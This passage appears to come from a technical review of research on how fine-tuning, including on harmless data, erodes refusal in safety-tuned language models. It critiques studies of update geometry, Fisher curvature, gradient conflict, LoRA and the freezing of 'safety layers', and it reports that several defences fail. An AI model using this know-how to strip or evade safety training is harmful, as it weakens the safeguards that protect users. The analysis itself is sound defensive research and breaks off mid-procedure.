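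The safety-tuned models weren't very safe. For Llama 2 7B, the base model had a harm score of 4.27, the safety-tuned version 3.54 and the released chat model 1.74. Fine-tuning the safety-tuned version on harmful data raised its score only to 3.84. The safety-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.41, compared with 2.80 for the chat model. Because safety tuning added so little refusal and harmful fine-tuning had so little to remove, the updates in these models may mostly reflect other things, such as the style of the answers.

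The comparison between pairs also depends on how spread out each update is. An update that needs more patterns to reach the chosen share of energy will overlap more with any other update by chance. The maths update came from five times as many examples as the harmful one, so the two may well be spread out differently.

Even so, the results suggest that harmful fine-tuning does not mainly reverse the alignment update. If it did, the two updates would have nearly the same output patterns, and their overlap would be close to 1 because MSO ignores sign.

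### Moving along the alignment update

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, seem to reach a different conclusion, because they find that the direction of the alignment update is special. They treated the whole update as one long vector and measured how far they could move the chat model's weights along it before the model became unsafe. They then did the same for the direction of an update from harmful fine-tuning.

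| Model | Along the alignment update | Along a harmful update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues describe the result as a "narrow safety basin", long in the direction of the alignment update and narrow across it. The harmful updates were almost exactly at right angles to the alignment update, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 in Llama-2 7B, whereas an exact reversal would have given −1. Yang and colleagues agree with Ponkshe and colleagues that harmful fine-tuning doesn't reverse the alignment update.

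Most harmless updates will also be nearly at right angles to the alignment update, because the weights have millions of dimensions, so that angle isn't what makes an update harmful. In a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00024 in magnitude. The 2025 preprint of *AsFT* reports averages between 0.0001 and 0.0009 for harmful updates from four datasets, all close to what chance would produce.

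Yang and colleagues report that random directions are more similar to the alignment update than harmful updates are, with a similarity of 0.0085. They take this as evidence that harmful updates are unusually far from the alignment update. However, 0.0085 is about 35 times the size expected for a random direction in such a matrix. It also barely varied between samples, while independent random directions should give values scattered on both sides of zero. The 0.0085 figure is therefore not a good measure of the similarity expected by chance.

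Random changes to a model's weights also provide the clearest evidence that a change at right angles to the alignment update isn't dangerous in itself. Yang and colleagues show, as earlier work had, that a chat model stays safe under moderate random changes, and nearly all of those changes are at right angles to the update.

The toy model with three weights shows the same asymmetry. Safety training changed only b, so the alignment direction involves only b. Starting from the trained model, b has to fall by 1 before refusal stops, and raising it never stops refusal. The steepest route, which lowers a and b and raises t, needs a total movement of only 0.43. It takes less movement because gradient descent selects it for removing refusal quickly, whereas the alignment direction wasn't selected for that purpose. This doesn't make changes to b inherently safe, and some changes that leave b alone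 are harmless. For example, raising a by 1 and t by 2 keeps the score at exactly 1, so the model refuses as firmly as before.

Moving the chat model's weights along the alignment update can't be safe at every distance either, because subtracting the whole update gives the base model, which has had no safety training. The basin must end before that point.

Yang and colleagues also tried penalising different parts of the update during fine-tuning on news articles mixed with some harmful examples. Penalising the part at right angles to the alignment update lowered the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy, while the share stayed high when they penalised the part parallel to the alignment update.

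This would be good evidence for the asymmetry if the penalties separated the two parts cleanly, but the preprint describes a shortcut that makes this doubtful. If D is the alignment update for one matrix, the method estimates the part of a new update along D using

DDᵀ / ‖D‖

The shortcut isn't a true projection. If D has a single output pattern with a singular value of 0.1, a true projection keeps all of any change along that pattern, whereas the shortcut keeps 0.01/0.1, or a tenth. When the singular values are small, the "along" penalty therefore applies to very little of the update, and the "right angles" penalty applies to almost all of it. The "right angles" penalty may then protect refusal mainly by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original.

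### One vector or a whole subspace

Yang and colleagues find that moving along the alignment update keeps a model safe. Ponkshe and colleagues find that keeping only the part of a harmful update that lies in the alignment update's top directions makes the model more harmful than keeping a random part of the same energy. These results describe very different sets of changes, so they need not conflict.

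The alignment update for one matrix is a single vector, but many other changes write along the same top output patterns, because each pattern can be paired with any input. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and half of the patterns, these changes fill a space of 2,048 × 4,096 dimensions, or about 8.4 million. One direction in that space can be safe even if many others are harmful.

The harmful and alignment updates had a cosine similarity near zero in one study and an above-chance MSO in the other. Both can be true because two updates can write to the same output in response to different inputs, as changes A and B do.

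### Gradients and finished updates

Other results concern gradients, which give the direction of a single training step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that the gradients for refusing harmful requests lie in a low-rank subspace, while those for ordinary tasks spread over many more dimensions. The two often point in opposing directions, so a step that improves the model at its task can also weaken refusal. *SafeGrad* (2025) argues that the same kind of conflict explains why some safer fine-tuning methods fail on heavily contaminated data.

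In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the gradient of a safety example has low rank. Its 20 strongest directions held 86% of its energy in Llama-2 7B chat and between 92% and 95% in newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen chat models. The output patterns of the gradient from a single general refusal also overlapped strongly with those of a gradient averaged over a set of safety examples. Three such refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94 on the same formula as MSO.

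Some of this low rank is automatic. For one weight matrix, the gradient is a sum with one term per token:

gradient = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + …

Here x is the input to the matrix at each token, and g measures how the loss responds to the matrix's output. Each token's term has rank one, so the rank of an example's gradient can't exceed its number of tokens. A short refusal will therefore have a low-rank gradient, and so will a short answer about cooking. Showing that low rank is specific to safety requires comparing safety examples with ordinary examples of the same length. The high overlap should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If the averaged gradient used 2,000 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.49.

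Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. Any step that makes one more likely makes the other less likely, so on the same request the gradients for refusing and complying point in exactly opposite directions. A real model can give many different answers, but these gradients should still tend to oppose each other whenever refusal and compliance compete.

Training a model to refuse and training it to stop refusing can produce different weight updates even if their gradients are exact opposites at any given point. In the toy model after safety training, the step that strengthens refusal fastest changes a, b and t in proportion to 2, 1 and −1, and the step that weakens it fastest is the exact reverse. But safety training changed only b. The cosine similarity between that update and the weakening step is −0.41, where −1 would mean exact opposites. They differ because the gradients are calculated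 at the trained model's weights, while safety training started from different weights.

In a real model, both updates also contain much that is unrelated to refusal. Suppose safety training moves the weights by 1 unit along a refusal direction and by 30 units along other directions. Harmful fine-tuning then moves them back by 1 unit along the refusal direction and by 30 units along yet other directions. The fine-tuning has reversed the entire change that matters for refusal, but the cosine similarity between the two updates is −1/901, or about −0.001.

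The gradient results are also consistent with the overlap results. Two gradients can oppose each other only if they share directions, and MSO counts shared directions regardless of sign. So a safety update and a maths update could overlap strongly, as they did in the safety-tuned models, even if every maths step weakened refusal.

Finished updates are also much less concentrated than these gradients. The preprint of *AsFT* measures a matrix's rank by dividing the sum of its singular values by the largest. By this measure, the alignment update in Llama-2 7B had an average rank of about 700 out of roughly 4,000. The harmful updates were more concentrated, with an average rank of 179, which fits with the success of LoRA attacks. But both averages are in the hundreds, so these updates involve far more than a single refusal direction.

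### How a strong subspace can miss refusal

Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by their energy, which can leave out the ones that matter for refusal. Suppose a safety update in one matrix has three output patterns. Two have singular values of 10 and change the tone and layout of answers. Only the third, with a singular value of 1, produces refusals. A harmful update has one pattern with a singular value of 10 that teaches a new style, and another with a singular value of 1 that cancels the refusal pattern.

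If we keep enough patterns to cover 90% of each update's energy, we keep the safety update's two strong patterns and the harmful update's one. We drop the refusal pattern, which holds only 0.5% of the safety update's energy and 1% of the harmful update's. Assuming the strong patterns of the two updates are at right angles, the MSO is 0, even though harmful fine-tuning has exactly cancelled the refusal pattern that safety training added.

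In this example, keeping all the energy would reveal the shared pattern. A real update has thousands of weak patterns, and keeping all the energy would bring in almost all of those too. When each set contains 90% of the possible directions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.9, and one shared direction makes no visible difference to the overlap.

The refusal pattern could plausibly be this weak. Arditi and colleagues ended most refusals in many models by editing the refusal direction out of the weights, which removes one output direction from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical output direction holds about 0.02% of a matrix's energy, so removing it changes the weights by about 1.6% of their overall size. But harmful fine-tuning doesn't have to work this way. Lee and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, most of the missing internal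 state lay outside any single direction.

The projection experiments avoid part of this problem because they test the model's behavior and don't rely on energy alone. They show that the harmful effect isn't confined to a few of the alignment update's strongest patterns. In Llama 2 7B, the top 1% of patterns raised the harm score from 1.74 to only 1.81, while the full rise was to 3.41. But the experiments don't show whether the effect is spread over many patterns or comes from a single weak one. A random half of all the directions contains about half of any particular direction, so it would keep about half of the push against refusal even if that push lay along a single direction.

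Choosing directions by their effect on refusal would be a more sensitive test. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025) do this when training models to resist attacks, by looking for singular vectors that contribute only to safety. *LSSF* (2026) reports a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from the model's general abilities, and uses it to restore safety in fine-tuned models. This conflicts with Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion, at least about separation. But restoring refusal would not show that harmful fine-tuning had removed it through the same directions, since a model can regain a behaviour through different changes from those that removed it.

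A comparison of activations has the same limitation. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded their models' activations on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts, then measured how much the main directions in each set overlapped. The harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the maths problems, and the researchers found no sign of a separate region for harmful prompts.

Yet linear probes can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on familiar data. This is compatible with a high overlap between the two groups' main directions. Suppose harmful prompts produce the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless prompts produce (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first number accounts for 99% of the energy (the sum of squares) in both groups, so they share a main direction and their overlap is 1. A probe that uses only the second number still separates them without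 error.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a particular model. But they object to the stronger assumption, behind several defences, that a model has a stable subspace which encodes only safety and which a developer can protect without affecting anything else the model learns.

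## How harmless fine-tuning reaches refusal

Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples can end most of a model's refusals. The reason is less obvious than for harmful fine-tuning, which removes refusal by rewarding compliance. If refusal depends on only a few directions in the weights, an update unrelated to safety should miss them. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update would put only about one part in 8 million of its squared length into those directions.

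Ponkshe and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning could avoid a separate set of safety directions, because they found no such set. Other researchers accept the idea and explain the damage in different ways. Fine-tuning might start outside the sensitive directions and then curve into them. It might disrupt a late stage of the model that turns recognised harm into a refusal. Or the gradients of harmless examples might push directly against refusal.

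### Curving into the sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, develop the idea of a curving path into a mathematical law. They measure safety by the log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the loss of log-probability is approximately

loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the change in all the weights, written as one long vector. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of the model's own answers. Moving the weights a small distance s in a direction with Fisher curvature λ changes those probabilities by about ½λs², measured as KL divergence.

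The argument depends on three conditions. *Low-rank sensitivity* means that a few directions have curvature of at least λ and the rest have almost none. *Initial orthogonality* means that the first fine-tuning step hardly moves the weights along these few directions. *Curvature coupling* means that the gradient turns towards these directions as the weights change, with a strength of at least γ.

Early in training, the weights follow the path

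Δθ ≈ −t·g + ½t²·Hg

where t is training time (the number of steps times their size), g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and H holds that loss's second derivatives, which determine how the gradient changes along the way. The −t·g term adds almost nothing in the sensitive directions because of initial orthogonality. The other term moves the weights at least ½γt² into them. Using that distance as s gives

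loss ≈ ½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8

In the paper's formal definition γ already includes the curvature, so the proof itself ends with γ²t⁴.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let w be a weight the new task needs and s a weight refusal is sensitive to, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −w − 0.1ws. At the start, changing s does nothing for the task, so training moves only w. Once w has grown, raising s also lowers the loss, and training pushes s up at a rate of about 0.1w. With λ = 100, the approximate results are:

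| Training time | w | s | Safety loss, ½λs² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 32 |

Doubling the training time multiplies s by 4 and the safety loss by 16. If the task had pushed on s from the start, s would have grown in proportion to time, and doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only 4.

Springer and colleagues use the law to explain why safety can seem to fail suddenly. The law also implies that a defence will stop working as training continues if it removes the sensitive part of the first gradient but never updates its list of sensitive directions.

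### Assumptions behind the law

The main proof assumes that the chat model already gives every ideal answer exactly the ideal probability. An appendix relaxes this by assuming a lower bound on the safety loss instead. The proof also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, estimates the gradient from small random batches, and usually uses an optimiser that rescales it.

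A more serious difficulty is an error term that grows as t³. At t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times as large as t⁴, so the error could exceed the effect that the proof is meant to guarantee. Any leftover overlap in the first gradient also adds a drift proportional to t, which is larger than a t² drift when t is small. The law could therefore hold only in a middle stretch of training, after the t⁴ term has outgrown these other terms but before the approximations break down. Springer and colleagues don't show that real models have such a stretch.

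The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change. The main text says that this adds only constant factors and smaller corrections, but the appendix subtracts a term that grows as t², like the drift. The t⁴ law holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. The loss of safety that the paper calls "inevitable" is therefore inevitable only for models and tasks that meet conditions nobody has measured.

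### How far the experiments test it

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven small datasets. Their experiments test whether the Fisher matrix has a few dominant directions and whether updates that overlap with those directions do more harm. They don't test the t⁴ law, because they don't measure how the safety loss grows over time, the initial overlap or γ.

The Fisher matrix had a few dominant directions in every kind of weight matrix, but the researchers estimated it from only 100 safe answers in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the answers are about. The researchers also didn't compare safety with an ordinary ability, so the result doesn't show that safety is unusually concentrated.

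The overlap test calculates ΔθᵀFΔθ for each finished update, which is roughly twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. After full fine-tuning, the score was higher for explicitly harmful examples, bad medical advice and risky financial advice than for dialogue summaries, mathematics and randomly chosen Alpaca instructions. Since the higher-scoring datasets all contained harmful material, the most relevant dataset for harmless fine-tuning was 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety. Training on them raised the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, to about 3.7 in both models, yet their overlap score was not clearly different from those of the harmless sets. After LoRA training, the overlap score did not clearly track harm for any type of data.

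In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far its weights moved in the direction of an update from harmful training. The weights moved fastest at the start and then slowed, whereas a t² drift would start slowly and speed up. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast movement, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed.

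This is only indirect evidence against the drift part of the law, because the direction of a harmful update is not the same thing as the Fisher matrix's sensitive directions. Wang and colleagues made the harmful update by supervised fine-tuning, so some of the early movement towards it may occur in supervised fine-tuning on any data. The late collapse does fit the idea that a model can change by a certain amount before refusal fails.

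Cao and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise much earlier than a t⁴ curve would. About two-fifths of the increase came in the first eighth of training, when a t⁴ curve would have reached only 1/4,096 of its final height. This doesn't refute the law, which concerns log-probability near the start of training rather than compliance over a whole run, but it does show that the law poorly describes how refusal rates change in practice.

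### Trouble near the output

Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent harmful content before safety training, and that safety training then changes its late layers so that these representations lead to refusal. In their account, harmless fine-tuning disrupts this routing without erasing the representations.

Researchers gave the released Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals. Both versions of each model then refused every harmful test request. Fine-tuning the Llama versions on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 85.7% for the one trained on 256 refusals and 59.6% for the one trained on about 10,000. The rate for a version trained with DPO rose from 0% to 67.0%, so the weakness isn't limited to supervised safety training.

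To locate the change, Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix and used its largest eigenvalue to measure curvature. In the released Llama model, safety was more concentrated than the ability to answer science questions, with the top direction holding 49% of the total measured curvature for safety and 27% for science. Extra safety training lowered the safety curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. The starting point was already a chat model, so this result describes additional refusal training, not safety training from scratch.

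After the hundred Alpaca examples, safety curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. In a model trained on science questions, the curvature for answering them rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the refusal route fragile just before the output. But they measured the curvature after refusal had failed, so the increase could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

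### Curvature or confidence?

The two theories seem to conflict. Springer and colleagues' law requires sharp safety directions, but Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training makes them much flatter. Taken at face value, the law implies that if λ fell a hundredfold and γ stayed the same, a given safety loss would take only 3.2 times as long (the fourth root of 100).

The size of the fall is doubtful, however, because Guo and colleagues used the *empirical* Fisher. The true Fisher averages over answers the model might give, while the empirical version uses the gradients for supplied answers, here refusals, and those gradients shrink as the model gets better at predicting the answers. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher goes to zero when a model fits its training data perfectly,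 even where the real curvature doesn't.

Suppose a model can only refuse, with probability p, or comply. Measured against the score that controls refusal, the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)² and the true Fisher is p(1 − p):

| Probability of refusal | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

Raising the probability of refusal, p, from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the empirical value a hundredfold but the true value only ninefold. Guo and colleagues took their harmful requests from the same collection they had used for the extra safety training, so the model probably fit those requests very closely. Its greater confidence could therefore account for much of the flattening. The later rise has a similar explanation, since a fall in p from 0.99 to about 0.967 would multiply the empirical value by 11.

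Confidence doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. A worse fit should raise the values throughout the model, but the middle layers' values kept falling as the last layer's rose. Repeating the measurement with the true Fisher would help separate the two effects. Kunstner and colleagues note that this need not take more computation, because one can draw a single answer from the model in place of each supplied answer. The choice of Fisher can also affect accuracy in practice. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) used Fisher values to protect old skills in an image classifier, and accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher and 83.3% with the empirical one.

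Even real flatness protects a model only against small changes. In the example above, the true Fisher rises from 0.0099 when the model refuses 99% of the time to 0.25 when it refuses half the time. A model can therefore start in a flat region and still lose refusal if training moves it far enough.

### What the last layer shows

Guo and colleagues also examined the activations with a logit lens, which converts the internal state after each layer into scores for the next word, as if the model ended there. They compared the highest score among a set of refusal words with the highest among a set of compliance words.

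In the model with 10,000 extra refusals, refusal words began to outscore compliance words in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. This supports the view that fine-tuning outweighs the tendency to refuse instead of deleting it. It also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that probes can still detect harm at the end of the request. But a logit lens can't show which layer caused compliance words to score higher.

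For that, Guo and colleagues used activation patching, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. They measured how much of the original lead for refusal words returned to the fine-tuned model:

effect = (lead after patching − lead in the fine-tuned model) / (lead in the safety-trained model − lead in the fine-tuned model)

Copying the safety-trained model's state into the fine-tuned model restored more of refusal words' lead over compliance words at deeper layers, reaching 96.9% at the last layer. Copying the fine-tuned model's last-layer state into the safety-trained model put compliance words ahead. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

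That conclusion doesn't follow, because copying the state after the last layer is almost the same as copying the answer. After that layer, the model only rescales the state and converts it into word scores. If fine-tuning had damaged only the second layer, the error would have passed through to the end of the model, and replacing the final state would still have removed it. We would therefore expect a result near 100% wherever the damage began.

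Earlier layers provide a better test, but this experiment may understate their effect because it replaced the state at only one position. After a patch in a middle layer, later attention blocks can still read the fine-tuned model's activations from the rest of the request. Lee and colleagues copied the state at every token and were able to restore refusal from the middle layers after harmful fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found that the change at the template's last token was visible by halfway through the layers in five of their eight models.

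### Quick recovery and selective damage

Refusal was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models damaged by a hundred harmless examples, and fifty did the same for models damaged by five thousand. Even without more training, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

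Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge behind refusal survived. That is plausible, but ten examples might also be enough to teach a crude new habit of refusing. A useful control would be to train a base model without safety training on the same ten examples. If it learned to refuse as quickly, the fast recovery would be weak evidence that anything survived from safety training. The evidence from the opening phrase has a similar weakness, since most text that starts with an apology goes on to decline something, and a base model would have learned that pattern too. Guo and colleagues also don't report whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, which was a serious side effect when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on supplied refusals.

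The routing account also implies that harmless fine-tuning damages refusal while largely sparing other abilities. The main Llama run supports this only weakly, because the released model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also fell, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its margin over guessing. After 5,000 examples, it scored only 28.0%.

The Qwen model is better evidence that refusal can fail with little damage to general knowledge. Its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. The clearest case is a low-rank fine-tuning run on the released Llama model, in which 5,000 examples raised attack success to 44.8% and lowered MMLU by only 3.3 points. But many of the largest refusal failures also came with damage to general knowledge.

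### Do harmless examples oppose refusal?

Many researchers have a simpler explanation, gradient conflict. If g is the gradient for the new task and r is the gradient for refusing harmful requests, one small training step of size η changes the refusal loss by about

−η (g · r)

When g · r is negative, the step makes refusals less likely. This does not require curvature, and the damage can begin with the first step.

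*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) ranks harmless examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful training. Fine-tuning on the hundred highest-ranked examples did far more damage than fine-tuning on a hundred random ones, and about as much as fine-tuning on a hundred openly harmful ones. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) attributes severe damage to fine-tuning on harmless examples that are outliers. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that task and safety gradients opposed each other in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

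*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) also finds persistent conflict between task gradients and refusal. Its method, SafeGrad, preserves safety by removing the part of each task gradient that opposes refusal. But a quarter of the training examples in that experiment were harmful, so conflict was to be expected, and the result is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on entirely harmless data.

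Guo and colleagues tested whether conflict was necessary by choosing the hundred Alpaca examples that each method ranked lowest. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Starting model | Before training | Random examples | Lowest by similarity to harmful data | Lowest by outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
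| With 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples that least resembled harmful data removed between 14% and 35% of the rise. Choosing the least unusual examples helped in two of the three models but made the third worse than random examples did. A few bad examples therefore can't be the whole explanation. The paper also reports that the highest-ranked examples did comparable damage, but its table omits them.

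The test doesn't rule out conflict in a broader sense. The ranking is relative, so even the lowest-ranked example in a collection may oppose refusal. The ranking also measures similarity to harmful training, not g · r directly, and a ranking made before training may go out of date because both gradients change as the weights move.

This last possibility brings gradient conflict close to Springer and colleagues' theory. In the two-weight example, the task gradient has no effect on s at first but pushes on it more as w grows, so this kind of curvature coupling creates a conflict that was absent at the start. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to measure g · r throughout a harmless fine-tuning run. A clearly negative value at the first step would favour direct conflict, while a value that began near zero and steadily fell would favour the curving path.

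### LoRA and full fine-tuning

How the trainer updates the weights can matter more than which harmless examples the model sees. On the same hundred Alpaca examples, full fine-tuning raised the released Llama model's attack success rate to 75.4%, while LoRA left it at 2.4%, below its starting value of 6.2%. The gap narrows with more data:

| Study | Model | Harmless examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
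|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 2.4% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 44.8% | 71.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 4.5% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 9.1% | 57.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,600 | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 1,600 | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |

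Guo and colleagues report attack success, while Cao and colleagues report harmful compliance across three instruction datasets, so results should be compared only within a row.

Guo and colleagues suggest that LoRA helps by preventing the rise in curvature near the output, but they don't report the curvature after LoRA training. LoRA's restriction to a few directions doesn't explain the result by itself either, because a few directions would be enough to reach refusal if refusal depended on only a few. The LoRA and full fine-tuning runs also used different training settings, which could account for part of the gap. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made harmless fine-tuning more damaging. *Benign Samples Matter!* also reports more harm at higher learning rates, up to a plateau. In short runs, LoRA may help mainly because it changes the model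 less, as the model's almost unchanged MMLU score after LoRA training suggests.

LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning also depends on the model. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, training on the hundred Alpaca examples selected for breaking safety raised Llama-3.2-3B's harm score from 1.11 to 1.18 with LoRA and to 3.70 with full fine-tuning. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods' scores were much closer on most of the harmless data, and LoRA did slightly more damage on mathematics problems (3.63 against 3.42). Cao and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on mathematics was almost always safe, but they tested larger models.

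LoRA training on harmless data sometimes strengthens refusal. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), it raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. But when 5% of the training examples were openly harmful, attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time after LoRA training. LoRA can therefore limit the accidental damage from harmless data, but it offers little protection when the data trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

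## Whether freezing the located region protects refusal

Unlike LoRA, which restricts the form a weight change can take, freezing restricts which weights can change. If refusal depends on one part of a model, a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could freeze that part and train only the rest. This works only while the company controls the training, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can change all of them. Even when the company does control it, freezing protects refusal only if fine-tuning can't remove refusal by changing the other weights.

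### A precedent from editing facts

Research on facts had already given a reason for doubt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and located each one with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, when a prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copied activations from the clean run into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

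tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If copying the activations at some layer raised the probability to 0.462, the effect there would be 0.5.

They also edited the model to give a false answer, using ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix. Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, as they should if tracing shows where to intervene. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

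Tracing had little variation to explain because the edits worked almost everywhere, with an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. This is bad for a defender because an edit can change an answer at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

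They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They also argue that finding where a model carries information, as tracing does, is different from testing where a change would alter the output, as editing does. Their experiments used short factual prompts and two older models, so they don't establish whether the same holds for refusal.

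### Freezing single weights

Wei and colleagues tested weight freezing on Llama-2-7B-chat. They ranked the weights by their importance to refusals, froze the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the attack success rate on plain harmful requests.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
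| none | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the model helped considerably to protect refusal during fine-tuning on ten examples, but very little during fine-tuning on a hundred. The examples were harmless, so the experiment did not test the harder case of someone trying to remove refusal.

The benefit at ten examples may have little to do with which weights were frozen. Freezing any two-thirds of a model would probably limit how much a very short training run could change it, and the experiment did not include a comparison run with randomly chosen weights frozen.

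Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. Fine-tuning could also use existing weights that their search missed, like t in the toy model. *SLDR* (2026) distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that reduce it, and notes that earlier methods of locating important layers ignore this difference. If a defence froze only the layers that increase refusal, fine-tuning could still strengthen the layers that reduce it.

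### Freezing the middle layers

Shen Li and three co-authors proposed both the idea of safety layers in the middle of a model and a defence based on it. The defence, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), freezes those layers and trains the others. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this preserves much of a model's safety without hurting its performance on the new task.

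Accounts differ on the training data used in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. Lee and colleagues describe ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Baek, in seminar slides on the paper, also lists a test with harmful data and notes that the researchers tried only a few models.

Lee and colleagues repeated the defence on the same four models, using only a hundred harmful examples. As a control, they froze an equally wide band of layers higher in the model. Before the attack, all four models refused at least 93% of harmful requests. The ranges below cover three training runs, and layers are numbered from 0.

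| Model | Safety layers | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, safety layers frozen | Refusal, higher band frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

The defence failed on all four models, and only in Gemma was there much sign that the choice of layers mattered.

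The frozen layers could be the wrong ones. *Surgery* (2026) finds that different methods of locating safety layers largely agree that early and middle layers matter most, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce the procedure that set the exact boundaries. A fairer test would freeze the layers that an actual attack was found to damage.

### Finding the recovery depth

Lee and colleagues made that measurement with activation patching on their six attacked models. For each harmful request, the procedure has four steps:

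1. The original model processes the request, and the researchers record its full internal state after one chosen layer, for every token.
2. The attacked model processes the same request. At the chosen layer, the researchers replace its state with the recorded one, and the attacked model's remaining layers choose the next token.
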